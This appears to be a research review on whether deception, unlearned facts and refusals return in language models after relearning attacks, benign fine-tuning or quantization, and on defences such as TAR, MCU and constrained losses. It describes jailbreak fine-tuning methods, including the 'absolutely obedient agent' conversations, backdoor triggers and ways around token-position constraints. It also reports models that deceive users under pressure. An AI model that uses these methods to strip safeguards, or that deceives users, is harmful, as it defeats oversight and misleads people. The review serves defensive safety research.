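A badly chosen attack can make removal look durable. When Tang and Khanna ran counterfactual distillation on QwQ with a different selection of training examples, the ten exact pairs raised the rate only to 2.6% and 18.3% in two runs, but ten flattery pairs raised it to 79.9%. An attack with too few steps can also be misleading. After they merged the LoRA adapter into QwQ's weights and attacked with a new adapter, ten exact pairs left the rate at 2.2% and 3.3% in two runs, while twenty-five pairs raised it to 88.3%. A new adapter normally starts with no effect on the model, which may explain the delay.

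Training on more exact pairs doesn't always bring back more deception. On R1, the deception rate after counterfactual distillation was 82.5% with ten exact pairs but 56.3% with twenty-five. On QwQ, using a larger adapter or a full pass through the forget set during removal didn't prevent deception from returning, as ten exact pairs still raised the rate to 82.4% and 72.9%, respectively. Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

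### Did the models relearn or learn afresh?

As a control, Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten exact pairs and tested them on questions where they had not previously given in to the user. QwQ then gave in on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%. When the models were trained on the same pairs after counterfactual distillation, QwQ gave in on 65.2% of the full set of test questions and R1 on 82.5%. They infer that the deception came back far more readily than it could be taught.

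The comparison supports that conclusion, more clearly for R1 than for QwQ, but the control has flaws. It covers only about 80 questions for QwQ and fewer than 40 for R1, all of them questions on which the original models had resisted pressure. Deception was probably harder to teach on these questions than on average, which would exaggerate the gap. But the original models already gave in on most other questions, so the control may have learned faster than a model that had never flattered users. A better test would compare both models on the same questions, or use a control without the behaviour.

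R1's results also suggest that the attack did more than restore the earlier behaviour. Training on the same ten pairs raised the original model's overall rate only from 65.0% to 66.0%, but it raised the rate of the model from which deception had been removed to 82.5%. If the training had only restored the earlier behaviour, the two models should have ended with similar rates. Some of the rise may therefore be new learning, or an effect of the removal training on how the model responds to further updates.

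To explain why the removal was so easy to reverse, Tang and Khanna examined the activations at the last token of each prompt. After counterfactual distillation, a simple classifier could still tell prompts with pressure from prompts without it, with 93–99% accuracy. They also measured the average position of the pressured prompts along the direction in activation space that separated the two kinds of prompt in the original model. At layer 56, late in the network, this position moved from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on R1. At layer 8, the direction itself had changed little.

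The researchers think that the model still detects the pressure and that its late layers add an offset, which a few training steps can cancel. Lee and colleagues found a similar offset in GPT-2 after DPO. But the classifier's success is weak evidence for this interpretation, because the pressured prompts contain different text, and any model that still processes its prompt would probably represent that difference. The researchers also did not measure the offset after the attack, so they did not show that relearning cancels it.

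The gradients offer a more general explanation. Let L be the loss on honest answers and g the gradient of the loss on deceptive ones. An attack step of size η changes the weights by −ηg and therefore changes L by approximately

−η ⟨∇L, g⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt compete for probability, so the two gradients tend to point in opposite directions. If ∇L is (1, 0) and g is (−0.8, 0.6), their inner product is −0.8, and a step of size 0.1 raises the loss on honest answers by 0.08. This explains why training on deception weakens honesty, but it applies equally to a model that was always honest. It therefore gives no reason to expect relearning to be faster than fresh learning.

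### The evidence on suppression losses

Counterfactual distillation and PACT contain no suppression loss, and Tang and Khanna report no relearning results for NPO or DPO alone. Their experiments therefore don't show whether deception would return as quickly after training with those losses. The relearning tests include NPO only as an extra term in a version of counterfactual distillation that resisted some of the attacks.

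For facts, the evidence is more direct. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate of at least 88% covers gradient ascent with a retain loss. Ataee and Triantafillou describe the models trained with NPO, SimNPO and DPO as readily reversible, but say only that the three methods' gains in accuracy fall between 5.9 and 30.2 points. The lowest figure probably belongs to DPO. By the earlier estimate, DPO had reduced accuracy by only 5 or 6 points, so a gain of 5.9 would reverse all of that small loss. NPO and SimNPO had reduced accuracy by at least 16 points, so the same gain for either would mean that most of the forgetting had lasted.

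NPO looked more durable in the earlier experiments by Yang, Kim and colleagues. When they retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts, far fewer of the remaining facts came back after NPO than after gradient ascent alone. But their test sets were small, and the amount of retraining differed. The losses may differ in how well they keep facts suppressed, but the studies are too dissimilar to say by how much.

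Harmful answers are harder to test because there is almost no suitable control. Pre-trained models often answer harmful requests before any safety training, as Llama and Gemma did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A control without the behaviour would need pre-training on data with the harmful material removed. Comparing a suppressed model with one that has had only refusal training is more practical, and would at least show whether the suppression loss makes unsafe answers return more slowly.

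## Do they return after ordinary, harmless updates?

Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in unsafe answers. A company might train it on old customer emails, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. These updates don't involve the responses the developer tried to suppress, but they change the weights that the suppression depends on.

### Refusals after everyday instructions

The early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both are old models, and their safety training relied on instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers fine-tuned each model for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. They used the officially recommended settings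 for Llama.

They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
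| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates vary because each dataset has its own system prompt. The researchers kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts can't explain the increases. The loss of safety was partial and uneven across topics. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable topics. Training on just ten openly harmful examples raised the rate much further, to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% on Llama.

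*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) reports the same effect in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). After one epoch on Alpaca with LoRA adapters, the share of its answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful rose from 1.4% to 13.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share rose from zero to 23.7%. With adapters of twice the rank, the rates were 14.5% for the newer model and 31.7% for the older one. The newer model's rate rose less, but it was still about ten times what it had been.

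Training on a narrow task can have the same effect. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

### Which harmless data do the damage

Not every harmless dataset weakens refusals. When Bach and Tran trained on 15,000 commonsense questions, attack success was at most 0.19%, equivalent to about one success in 520 prompts. They think the focus on reasoning kept the model safe, but the mathematics result counts against this explanation because those problems also require reasoning. They also measured attack success differently here, by searching the answers for refusal phrases instead of using the classifier.

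Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content can still make a model obey harmful requests. One attack in the 2023 study trained models on ten handwritten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". In some, the model restates this identity. In others, it declares its obedience and then fulfils an innocent request, such as writing something funny about cats. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the conversations. After five training steps, Llama's rate of harmful answers had risen from zero to 72.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reached 87.3% after ten epochs. The test requests used the same framing, which had not worked on the original models.

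No ordinary customer would write such conversations, but some ordinary examples may have a milder version of the same effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He et al. (2024) selected the harmless examples that most resembled harmful data in a model's activations or gradients, and that fine-tuning on them weakened safety. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning models that take audio input on harmless recordings chosen in this way raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

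After this training, the audio models could still detect harmful requests but refused fewer of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for text models aligned with supervised fine-tuning or DPO: harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the output that implements refusals. Both accounts fit Orgad and colleagues' finding that models could recognise harmful requests even when other parts of their safety mechanisms no longer worked. On this view, harmless fine-tuning can bring back unsafe responses just by weakening the step from recognising a request to refusing it, without teaching the model anything about weapons.

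### Same topic or same kind of sentence?

Unlearned facts can also return after training on data that don't contain them, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, argues that the form of the sentences in those data matters more than whether their topic is related to the unlearned facts.

The main experiment used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The researchers made a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat unlearn ten authors and then tested whether it could still give their full names. A typical test question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Before the test, they trained the model further in one of two ways:

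- **Same topic:** questions about the forgotten authors that did not ask for their names, such as where a named author was born.
- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

The researchers measured similarity of form with

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and |s| is the length of a text. "Born in Oslo" and "Born in Rome" have 12 characters each and differ by four substitutions, so their similarity is 0.67. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

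In one set of results, the model had recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps of same-form training and 80% after 23 steps. With same-topic training, it recovered none, even after 47 steps. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests the test had only about ten questions, but a gap of eight names is hard to attribute to chance.

The study also includes a control that many relearning tests lack. The researchers gave the same further training to a model that had never been trained on the ten authors, and it never produced any of the names. The names that the unlearned model produced therefore came from what it had retained.

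The correct answer returns because unlearning had mostly suppressed the repeated phrasing around the name, such as "The full name of the author is". Suppose the model starts its answer this way with probability 0.001 and, when it does, gives the right name with probability 0.9. The probability of the full answer is then only 0.0009. If training on other authors raises the probability of the opening to 0.8, the probability of the full answer rises to 0.72, although the training data contain nothing about this author.

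Another experiment supports this account. When the researchers reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the names themselves became improbable, and after 50 unlearning steps, same-form training no longer brought them back.

However, the two training sets differ in task as well as in form and topic. The test and the same-form questions supply facts and require a name, while the same-topic questions supply the name and require a fact. The result therefore doesn't show whether the wording or the task matters more.

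Another experiment, on Zephyr-7B, gets closer to separating them. The researchers used gradient ascent to unlearn biomedical articles, including a passage about the enzyme ACE. They then replaced the key terms in some of the passage's sentences with unrelated words, producing text such as "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". About 24 steps of training on this near-nonsense almost fully restored the model's answers to five questions about the original passage. Training on nonsense questions and answers modelled on the test questions restored much less, so practice at answering can't be the main reason for the recovery. But the altered text still contained the word "ACE", so some of the topic remained.

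### The disagreement with BLUR

Results on BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, had suggested that topic was the dominant factor. BLUR sorts the further training data into three levels by relevance to what the model unlearned. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the highest level is text about the character, the middle is text about wizards and magic, and the lowest is "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text. More relevant text brought back more of the forgotten answers.

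*Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies two problems with this comparison. BLUR trained for one epoch on each dataset, so models trained on larger datasets received more training steps. It also measured recovery only at the end, although recovery rises and falls during training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* instead used the same number of steps for every dataset, tested the model after each step and reported the highest score. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, placeholder text led to about as much recovery as text about Harry Potter.

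This is a convincing objection to BLUR's ranking, but weaker support for the alternative. In the Harry Potter test, the similarity scores were 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182, from the highest level of relevance to the lowest. Differences this small can hardly explain much, and unrelated texts may also score about 0.18. It seems more likely that the suppression in these models was so shallow that almost any further training disturbed it. Yang, Kim and colleagues also brought back unlearned facts by retraining on general instructions, which supports this explanation.

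A second Harry Potter experiment gives clearer evidence that the form of the training text matters more than its content. Training on questions such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" restored answers about Harry Potter, while training on paragraphs about Harry Potter did little, even though they contained answers to five of the ten test questions. However, some scores rose above those of the original model, which had only been pre-trained, so practice in answering questions probably accounts for part of the gain.

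### A removal that survived harmless training

Tang and Khanna found that training on harmless data brought back little of the deception that counterfactual distillation had removed. They trained the distilled models for 100 steps on the original models' honest answers to related questions, asked without any pressure. On the string-matching measure, deception under pressure rose from 1.1% to 2.2% on QwQ (three more questions out of 273) and from 4.9% to 5.8% on R1 (one more out of 103). Ten steps on deceptive answers, at the same learning rate and batch size, had brought most of the deception back.

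Tang and Khanna contrast their result with the loss of safety under harmless fine-tuning in earlier work. But their update was unusually gentle. If a model trains on random samples of its own answers, the average gradient is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over every possible answer y, and p(y) is the probability that the model gives it. The individual steps add some noise but have no overall direction. Tang and Khanna's training answers came from the original models, and in the absence of pressure the edited models answered about as accurately as the originals. The update was therefore probably close to this case. The researchers had also selected the answers for being correct, so any remaining push would favour honesty. A customer's data would usually differ much more from what the model already writes.

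The result is also weak evidence about suppression losses, because counterfactual distillation doesn't contain one. A variant with an added NPO term went from 3.7% before the harmless training to 2.2% after it on QwQ. On R1 it ended at 10.7%, compared with 6.8% and 8.7% before the harmless training in two runs. The test had only 103 questions, so that rise is too small to interpret. Tang and Khanna did not report this test for NPO alone, DPO or PACT.

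### What the comparisons separate

The table compares the updates whose training settings are known. The first two rows show harmful answers, the next two show recovered names, and the last shows deception.

| Further training data | Model | Learning rate | Steps (batch size) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00002 | about 400 (128) | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ten obedient-agent conversations | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00005 | 5 (10) | 0% → 72.1% |
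| Names of other authors | Llama-2-7B-Chat, TOFU version | 0.0001 | 23 (16) | 80% recovered |
| Other facts about the forgotten authors | Llama-2-7B-Chat, TOFU version | 0.0001 | 47 (16) | none recovered |
| Honest answers without pressure | QwQ-32B | 0.0001 | 100 (1) | 1.1% → 2.2% |

These experiments isolate the effect of the data's content best. Both TOFU rows use the same training settings and differ only in their data, but one shows no recovery and the other shows 80%. Tang and Khanna's comparison between honest and deceptive answers isolates content similarly well. "Distance" from the suppressed response is harder to define, because data can be close to it in topic, wording, task or willingness to comply. The same-topic questions had no effect even though they contained the forgotten names.

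The evidence on learning rate and number of steps is weaker. The 2023 study found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage when Llama was trained on Alpaca. But one epoch takes about 3,000 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 400 at 128, so the effect of batch size can't be separated from that of the number of steps. Training for more epochs did not always make the model more harmful. The study suggests that overfitting had also impaired the model's ability to answer harmful requests.

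*Rethinking Benign Relearning* claims that forgotten facts return faster with LoRA than when all the weights are trained. But the LoRA runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA itself caused the faster return. The higher rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because LoRA normally needs one.

The same study compares the losses most directly. The researchers suppressed the authors' names with gradient ascent, NPO, DPO or training on "I don't know" answers, and then gave every model the same-form training. The names disappeared sooner with DPO and the "I don't know" answers, but came back almost completely within a few steps. Recovery was consistently lower after gradient ascent and NPO. The researchers conclude that training a model to refuse masks information more than it removes it.

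That conclusion needs a check on the model's general ability, which the comparison lacks. In another test in the study, the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers about authors it was supposed to remember after unlearning with the original questions, compared with 0.41 after unlearning with reworded questions. If gradient ascent or NPO did similar damage here, low recovery could reflect a damaged model. The experiment also concerns invented names, so it doesn't show whether harmful answers would return faster after DPO than after NPO.

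### Compressing a model

Quantization is a common way to compress a model. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values, so the weight can be stored in fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow only 16, so the gaps between values over the same range are 17 times as wide with four bits.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights can erase small changes. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and safety training has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, both round to 0.5, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without the training. Lee and colleagues found that DPO hardly changed GPT-2's weights, so this is a reasonable worry for suppression losses.

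Rounding also exaggerates some changes. If training moved a weight from 0.545 to 0.555, rounding turns that into a change from 0.5 to 0.6, which is ten times as large. If the weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, about one in ten will cross a rounding boundary, and the average change will still be 0.01. Rounding then preserves the suppression on average but makes it noisier. For 100 weights whose changes all push in the same direction, the average total change is 1, with a typical error of about 0.3 (30%), while for 10,000 weights it is 100, with a typical error of about 3 (3%). By this reasoning, suppression that depends on tiny changes to a few weights is more likely to be lost than suppression spread across the network.

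Real networks are more complicated, because rounding also changes the weights that safety training left alone, and those errors pass through many layers. None of the experiments above quantized a suppressed model, so they can't show how often unsafe answers return this way. In the closest test, Tang and Khanna merged a LoRA adapter into a model's weights, which should change the model only through rounding. With a version of their method trained to resist relearning, the deception rate went from 3.3% to 2.2% after merging on QwQ, and from 7.8% to 8.7% on R1. Four-bit compression rounds far more coarsely, so a developer who plans to release a compressed model would have to repeat the safety tests on it.

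## Can the suppression be made to last?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what others do with them, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release. A company that fine-tunes a model for its customers on its own servers chooses the training loss itself, so it can protect the earlier safety training while adding new skills.

### Simulating the attack during training

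TAR (tampering attack resistance) prepares a model for attacks by attacking it during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built each training step from two loops. The inner loop takes a copy of the current weights θ and fine-tunes it on harmful data for K steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how harmful the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. The objective is

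L(θ) = E_attack [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ]

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, E is an average over a collection of such attacks, and L_TR is the loss that measures harmfulness.

The exact gradient is expensive because the attacked weights depend on the original ones. For a single inner step of size η, it is

(I − ηH) ∇L_TR

where I is the identity matrix, H holds the second derivatives of the attacker's loss, and ∇L_TR is computed at the attacked weights. TAR drops the term ηH. In effect, it computes the gradient on the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

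Ordinary refusal training nearly stops once the model refuses reliably, but TAR keeps training long after that. Suppose the model is choosing between a refusal and an unsafe answer, and the refusal's logit is 5 higher, which gives it a probability of 0.993. The gradient of the ordinary likelihood loss with respect to this logit difference then has a magnitude of only 0.007. If TAR's simulated attack leaves the refusal's logit 1 lower than the unsafe answer's, the refusal's probability in the attacked copy of the model is 0.27 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.73.

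For hazardous knowledge, TAR's loss rewards high entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the attacker's loss would then be about 11.8 per token, the natural logarithm of 128,000. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a definite target, equal probabilities, so minimizing it does not drive any token's probability to zero.

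Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of up to 64 steps and then ran real attacks of 1,000 steps on biosecurity data that they had kept out of training. The safeguard could withstand attacks much longer than the simulated ones, and it became more robust as they increased the number of simulated steps from 8 to 64.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined TAR and SEAM (a 2025 method designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire) and found both vulnerable to simple attacks. A defence trained against simulated attacks can fail against an attack the simulation left out, and an attacker with the weights can try many settings.

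### Ten pairs and twenty-five pairs

Tang and Khanna adapted the idea to deception. They started from counterfactual distillation, which training on ten deceptive examples had largely undone. They added a loss term that simulates 16 steps of the relearning attack and then trains the model toward honest answers at the attacked weights, both with and without pressure. Each training step then takes ten times as much compute.

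They also tried adding an NPO term applied separately to each token of the deceptive answer. This method needs no simulated attack or extra computation, and it is the most direct test in these experiments of whether a suppression loss slows the return of a behaviour.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that the string-matching program flagged as deceptive, first for QwQ and then for R1. All three versions used the same training examples.

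| Attack | Counterfactual distillation alone | With simulated attacks | With per-token NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 / 8.7 | 3.3 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 6.8 |
| Ten forget-set pairs | 2.6 / 83.5 | 4.0 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 4.9 |
| Ten pairs from unseen questions | 75.8 / 82.5 | 3.7 / 9.7 | 2.9 / 7.8 |
| Twenty-five forget-set pairs | 81.7 / not run | 85.7 / 24.3 | 78.4 / 40.8 |
| Twenty-five pairs from unseen questions | 79.5 / not run | 67.4 / 33.0 | 19.0 / 49.5 |
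| Ten forget-set pairs, triple learning rate | not run | 72.9 / 49.5 | 84.2 / 54.4 |

With both additions, deception stayed suppressed after retraining on ten forget-set pairs. Where there was a second training run, it gave similar results. With twenty-five pairs, most of the deception returned on QwQ and a substantial part on R1. Fifty pairs raised R1's deception rate to 67.0% with simulated attacks. The NPO term therefore delayed relearning, but fifteen more pairs overcame much of the delay.

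The failures suggest that the suppression holds only until an attack moves the weights too far. The attack used Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Ten steps at twice the simulated learning rate, equivalent to about 20 ordinary steps, left deception at 11.0% on QwQ and 12.6% on R1. Attacks equivalent to about 25 and 30 steps brought back much more deception. But distance does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, simulating a longer attack should help, as it did for TAR, but twenty-five pairs still raised QwQ's deception rate to 84.2% when the researchers doubled the simulation to 32 steps.

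They also tried simulating four steps of plain gradient descent, which they describe as TAR's default. On R1, ten pairs completely undid the resulting suppression, with a rate of 82.5%. This is weak evidence against TAR, because TAR's own experiments simulated up to 64 steps and used a different loss.

Hardening also made the models worse at using their system prompts, beyond the damage counterfactual distillation had already done. The next table separates the two effects by comparing versions trained on the same examples.

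| Training | Secrets kept out of 30, QwQ / R1 | System-prompt rules followed | Reasoning that mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual distillation alone | 20 / 5 | 89.4% / 64.2% | 31% / 23% |
| With simulated attacks | 2 / 12 | 70.6% / 45.0% | 7% / 4% |
| With per-token NPO | 2 / 0 | 86.4% / 48.6% | 33% / 16% |

R1 kept more secrets with simulated attacks, but almost every other measure got worse or stayed about the same. On unfamiliar questions about lying under a persona, the NPO version of QwQ never finished reasoning in 32% of samples, and about 10% of its replies answered a question that nobody had asked. Its low rate of lying on these questions is therefore not evidence of honesty.

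Simulating a mixture of learning rates reduced the deception that returned under the faster attack from 72.9% to 37.7% on QwQ and from 49.5% to 32.0% on R1. However, QwQ then kept only four of ten secrets, down from nine for the original model, and R1 kept only one, down from ten. This loss of context may be avoidable, since Tang and Khanna have not combined hardening with PACT, their method for preserving the use of context.

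### Changes that are harder to reverse

A developer can instead try to change the model's internal representations so that they contain less information that later training could use to restore unsafe responses. Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. RMU also uses a random target, but pulls every harmful activation towards the same fixed point.

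In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked which of the changes that unlearning makes to a model's activations survive relearning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. On the forget set, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and many minor directions accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along minor directions were much more likely to last.

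A simplified model of training explains the difference. If σ_k² is the variance along direction k, the share of the change that T relearning steps reverse is approximately

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 3% in the second. The second would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%, so on this formula alone the protection is a delay. The researchers give a further argument that an attacker's gradients along minor directions average out, which would make the change hard to reverse even with unlimited steps.

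Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss. With h for the current activation and v_k for a dominant direction of length one, the remainder is

P(h) = h − Σ_k ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

One of the losses they modify, MLP Breaking, makes the output of an MLP layer perpendicular to what it was before unlearning. Writing h₀ for the original output, the modified loss for each token is

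max(0, ⟨P(h), P(h₀)⟩ / ‖P(h₀)‖²)

Suppose h₀ is (10, 2), with the first coordinate dominant, and training has so far changed h to (0, 2). The unmodified loss, which uses h and h₀ directly, has dropped from 1 to 0.04 and is almost satisfied, although the second coordinate hasn't changed. MCU excludes the first coordinate, so its loss is still 1 and still pushes the second to change.

The researchers followed Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on 80% of the unlearned facts and testing on the other 20%. They also tried CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient instead of the loss. The table gives percent accuracy on the test facts after unlearning and then after relearning.

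| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The final row shows much less recovery than the 88% or more that Deeb and Roger found. After relearning, accuracy on biology was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's general-knowledge score was 64.5% in that test, compared with 65.1% originally, so damage to the model can't explain the low recovery.

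Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by one to four points, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it by a further three to nine. The researchers emphasise how much accuracy rose during relearning. On cybersecurity, it rose by 17.0 points with CIR alone and 5.7 points with both. This comparison is too favourable to MCU, because the model with CIR alone started below chance and part of its rise only brought it back to chance. The final accuracies, 37.2% with CIR alone and 31.6% with both, are a fairer comparison.

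An ablation supports the explanation. With CIR in place, removing the dominant directions from the loss gave an accuracy of 31.6% on cybersecurity after relearning, while removing the same number of random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as CIR alone. But the method needs tuning. On biology, removing only two directions left accuracy at 36.7% after relearning, which is worse than not using MCU.

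The losses in these experiments act on activations, whereas gradient ascent and NPO depend only on token probabilities, so MCU can't be added to them directly. CIR edits the gradient, so in principle a developer could use it with either. The experiments concern facts and didn't test whether refusals or honest answers would become equally durable.

### A claim of irreversible forgetting

*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) claims "irreversible forgetting" of harmful behaviour. The method scores an answer for harmfulness, finds the token that contributes most to the harm and identifies the layers that most strongly promote that token. It then edits the output weights of those layers so that they no longer promote the token, while limiting how much the layers' outputs change on benign text.

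The tests do not support the word "irreversible", because the researchers did not train the edited models any further. They tried jailbreak prompts, reworded harmful questions and measured perplexity on harmful answers. One set of results is labelled "Unlearn", but it comes from retesting the edited models with the same categories of jailbreak prompt. The tests do show that unsafe answers became unlikely. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success on one set of prompts fell from 84.1% to 7.9%. Safe Unlearning reached 6.9% on the same prompts.

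The paper's examples also show that the model retained relevant knowledge. Before the edit, one harmful answer recommended a muscle relaxant as a poison. Afterwards, the model could still explain what the drug was and how it causes paralysis. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that benign knowledge survived, but the same knowledge could help the model reconstruct the harmful answer if further training undid the suppression.

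### Protecting refusals during later fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a safe model can add its own protection, meant to let the model learn the new task while limiting changes to the behaviour that safety depends on. This is easier to justify for ordinary customers, who want a new skill and have no reason to remove the refusals.

Qi and colleagues found that this part lies mainly in the first few tokens of a response, where fine-tuning on harmful answers also has its strongest effect. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the early tokens had the largest losses and gradients, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

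Their constrained loss lets the model learn every token but reduces the push as a token moves away from its original probability. Let r_t be the probability of token t divided by its probability under the original aligned model. The loss is

L = Σ_t (2/β_t) log(1 + r_t^(−β_t))

and the gradient for each token is

−[2 / (1 + r_t^(β_t))] ∇log p_t

This loss is per-token NPO with the ratio inverted, so it raises a token's probability, but more slowly as that probability rises. At the start every multiplier is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

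The constant β_t sets how quickly the multiplier on a token's gradient falls as training makes the token more probable. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. If training has made a token 100 times more probable, the multiplier is 0.18 at the first position, 0.0002 at the next four and 0.77 later on. A harmful opening therefore gains probability slowly, while the rest of the answer trains almost normally.

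The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for Llama-2-7B-Chat and then Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The backdoor attack fine-tunes the model to comply only when a hidden trigger is present.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.5 / 1.8 | 88.9 / 81.6 | 4.6 / 1.9 |
| "Obedient agent" conversations | 0 / 0 | 79.5 / 83.6 | 8.1 / 9.1 |
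| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 / 1.8 | 90.9 / 82.3 | 10.9 / 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 / 1.8 | 23.4 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| Database queries | 1.5 / 1.8 | 15.4 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 / 1.8 | 3.3 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.7 |

The protection usually did little harm to task performance. The models learned to write summaries and database queries about as well as with the ordinary loss. Llama's accuracy on mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary loss, while Gemma's was unaffected. Gemma lost hardly any safety on the harmless datasets even without the protection, so the evidence of protection on those datasets comes from Llama.

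The attacks came from earlier work and were not designed to get around the constraint. An attacker who knew about it could write answers that begin with five ordinary tokens and become harmful only afterwards, where the constraint is weak. A fine-tuning service that adopted this loss would have to test it on that kind of data too.

Before anyone fine-tunes the model, its developer can make refusals depend less on the first words of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The resulting model lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

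### Holding a few words in place

Bach and Tran protect certain words instead of certain positions. Their method, safety token regularization, selects words that are common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". During fine-tuning it adds a penalty when the logits of those words change:

L = L_task + λ × (average over positions of Σ_k (s_k − s_k⁰)²)

Here L_task is the ordinary likelihood loss, s_k is the current logit of safety token k, s_k⁰ is its logit in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no harmful requests, because it compares the logits on whatever text the customer supplies. In one test, each training step took about a third longer than with ordinary LoRA.

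Ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses to 23.7% on Llama-2 and 13.8% on Llama-3.1. Protecting only "I" kept the rates to 2.9% and 3.1%. With larger adapters, they fell to 0% and 1.5%. The models' loss on the new task rose only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.80 in one comparison.

The method also worked when the training data was 100 openly harmful examples. On Llama-2, ordinary LoRA training raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 62.3%, while training with the penalty kept it at 0%. On Llama-3, the rate rose from 12.7% to 47.3% without the penalty but fell to 4.0% when the penalty protected both "I" and "cannot".

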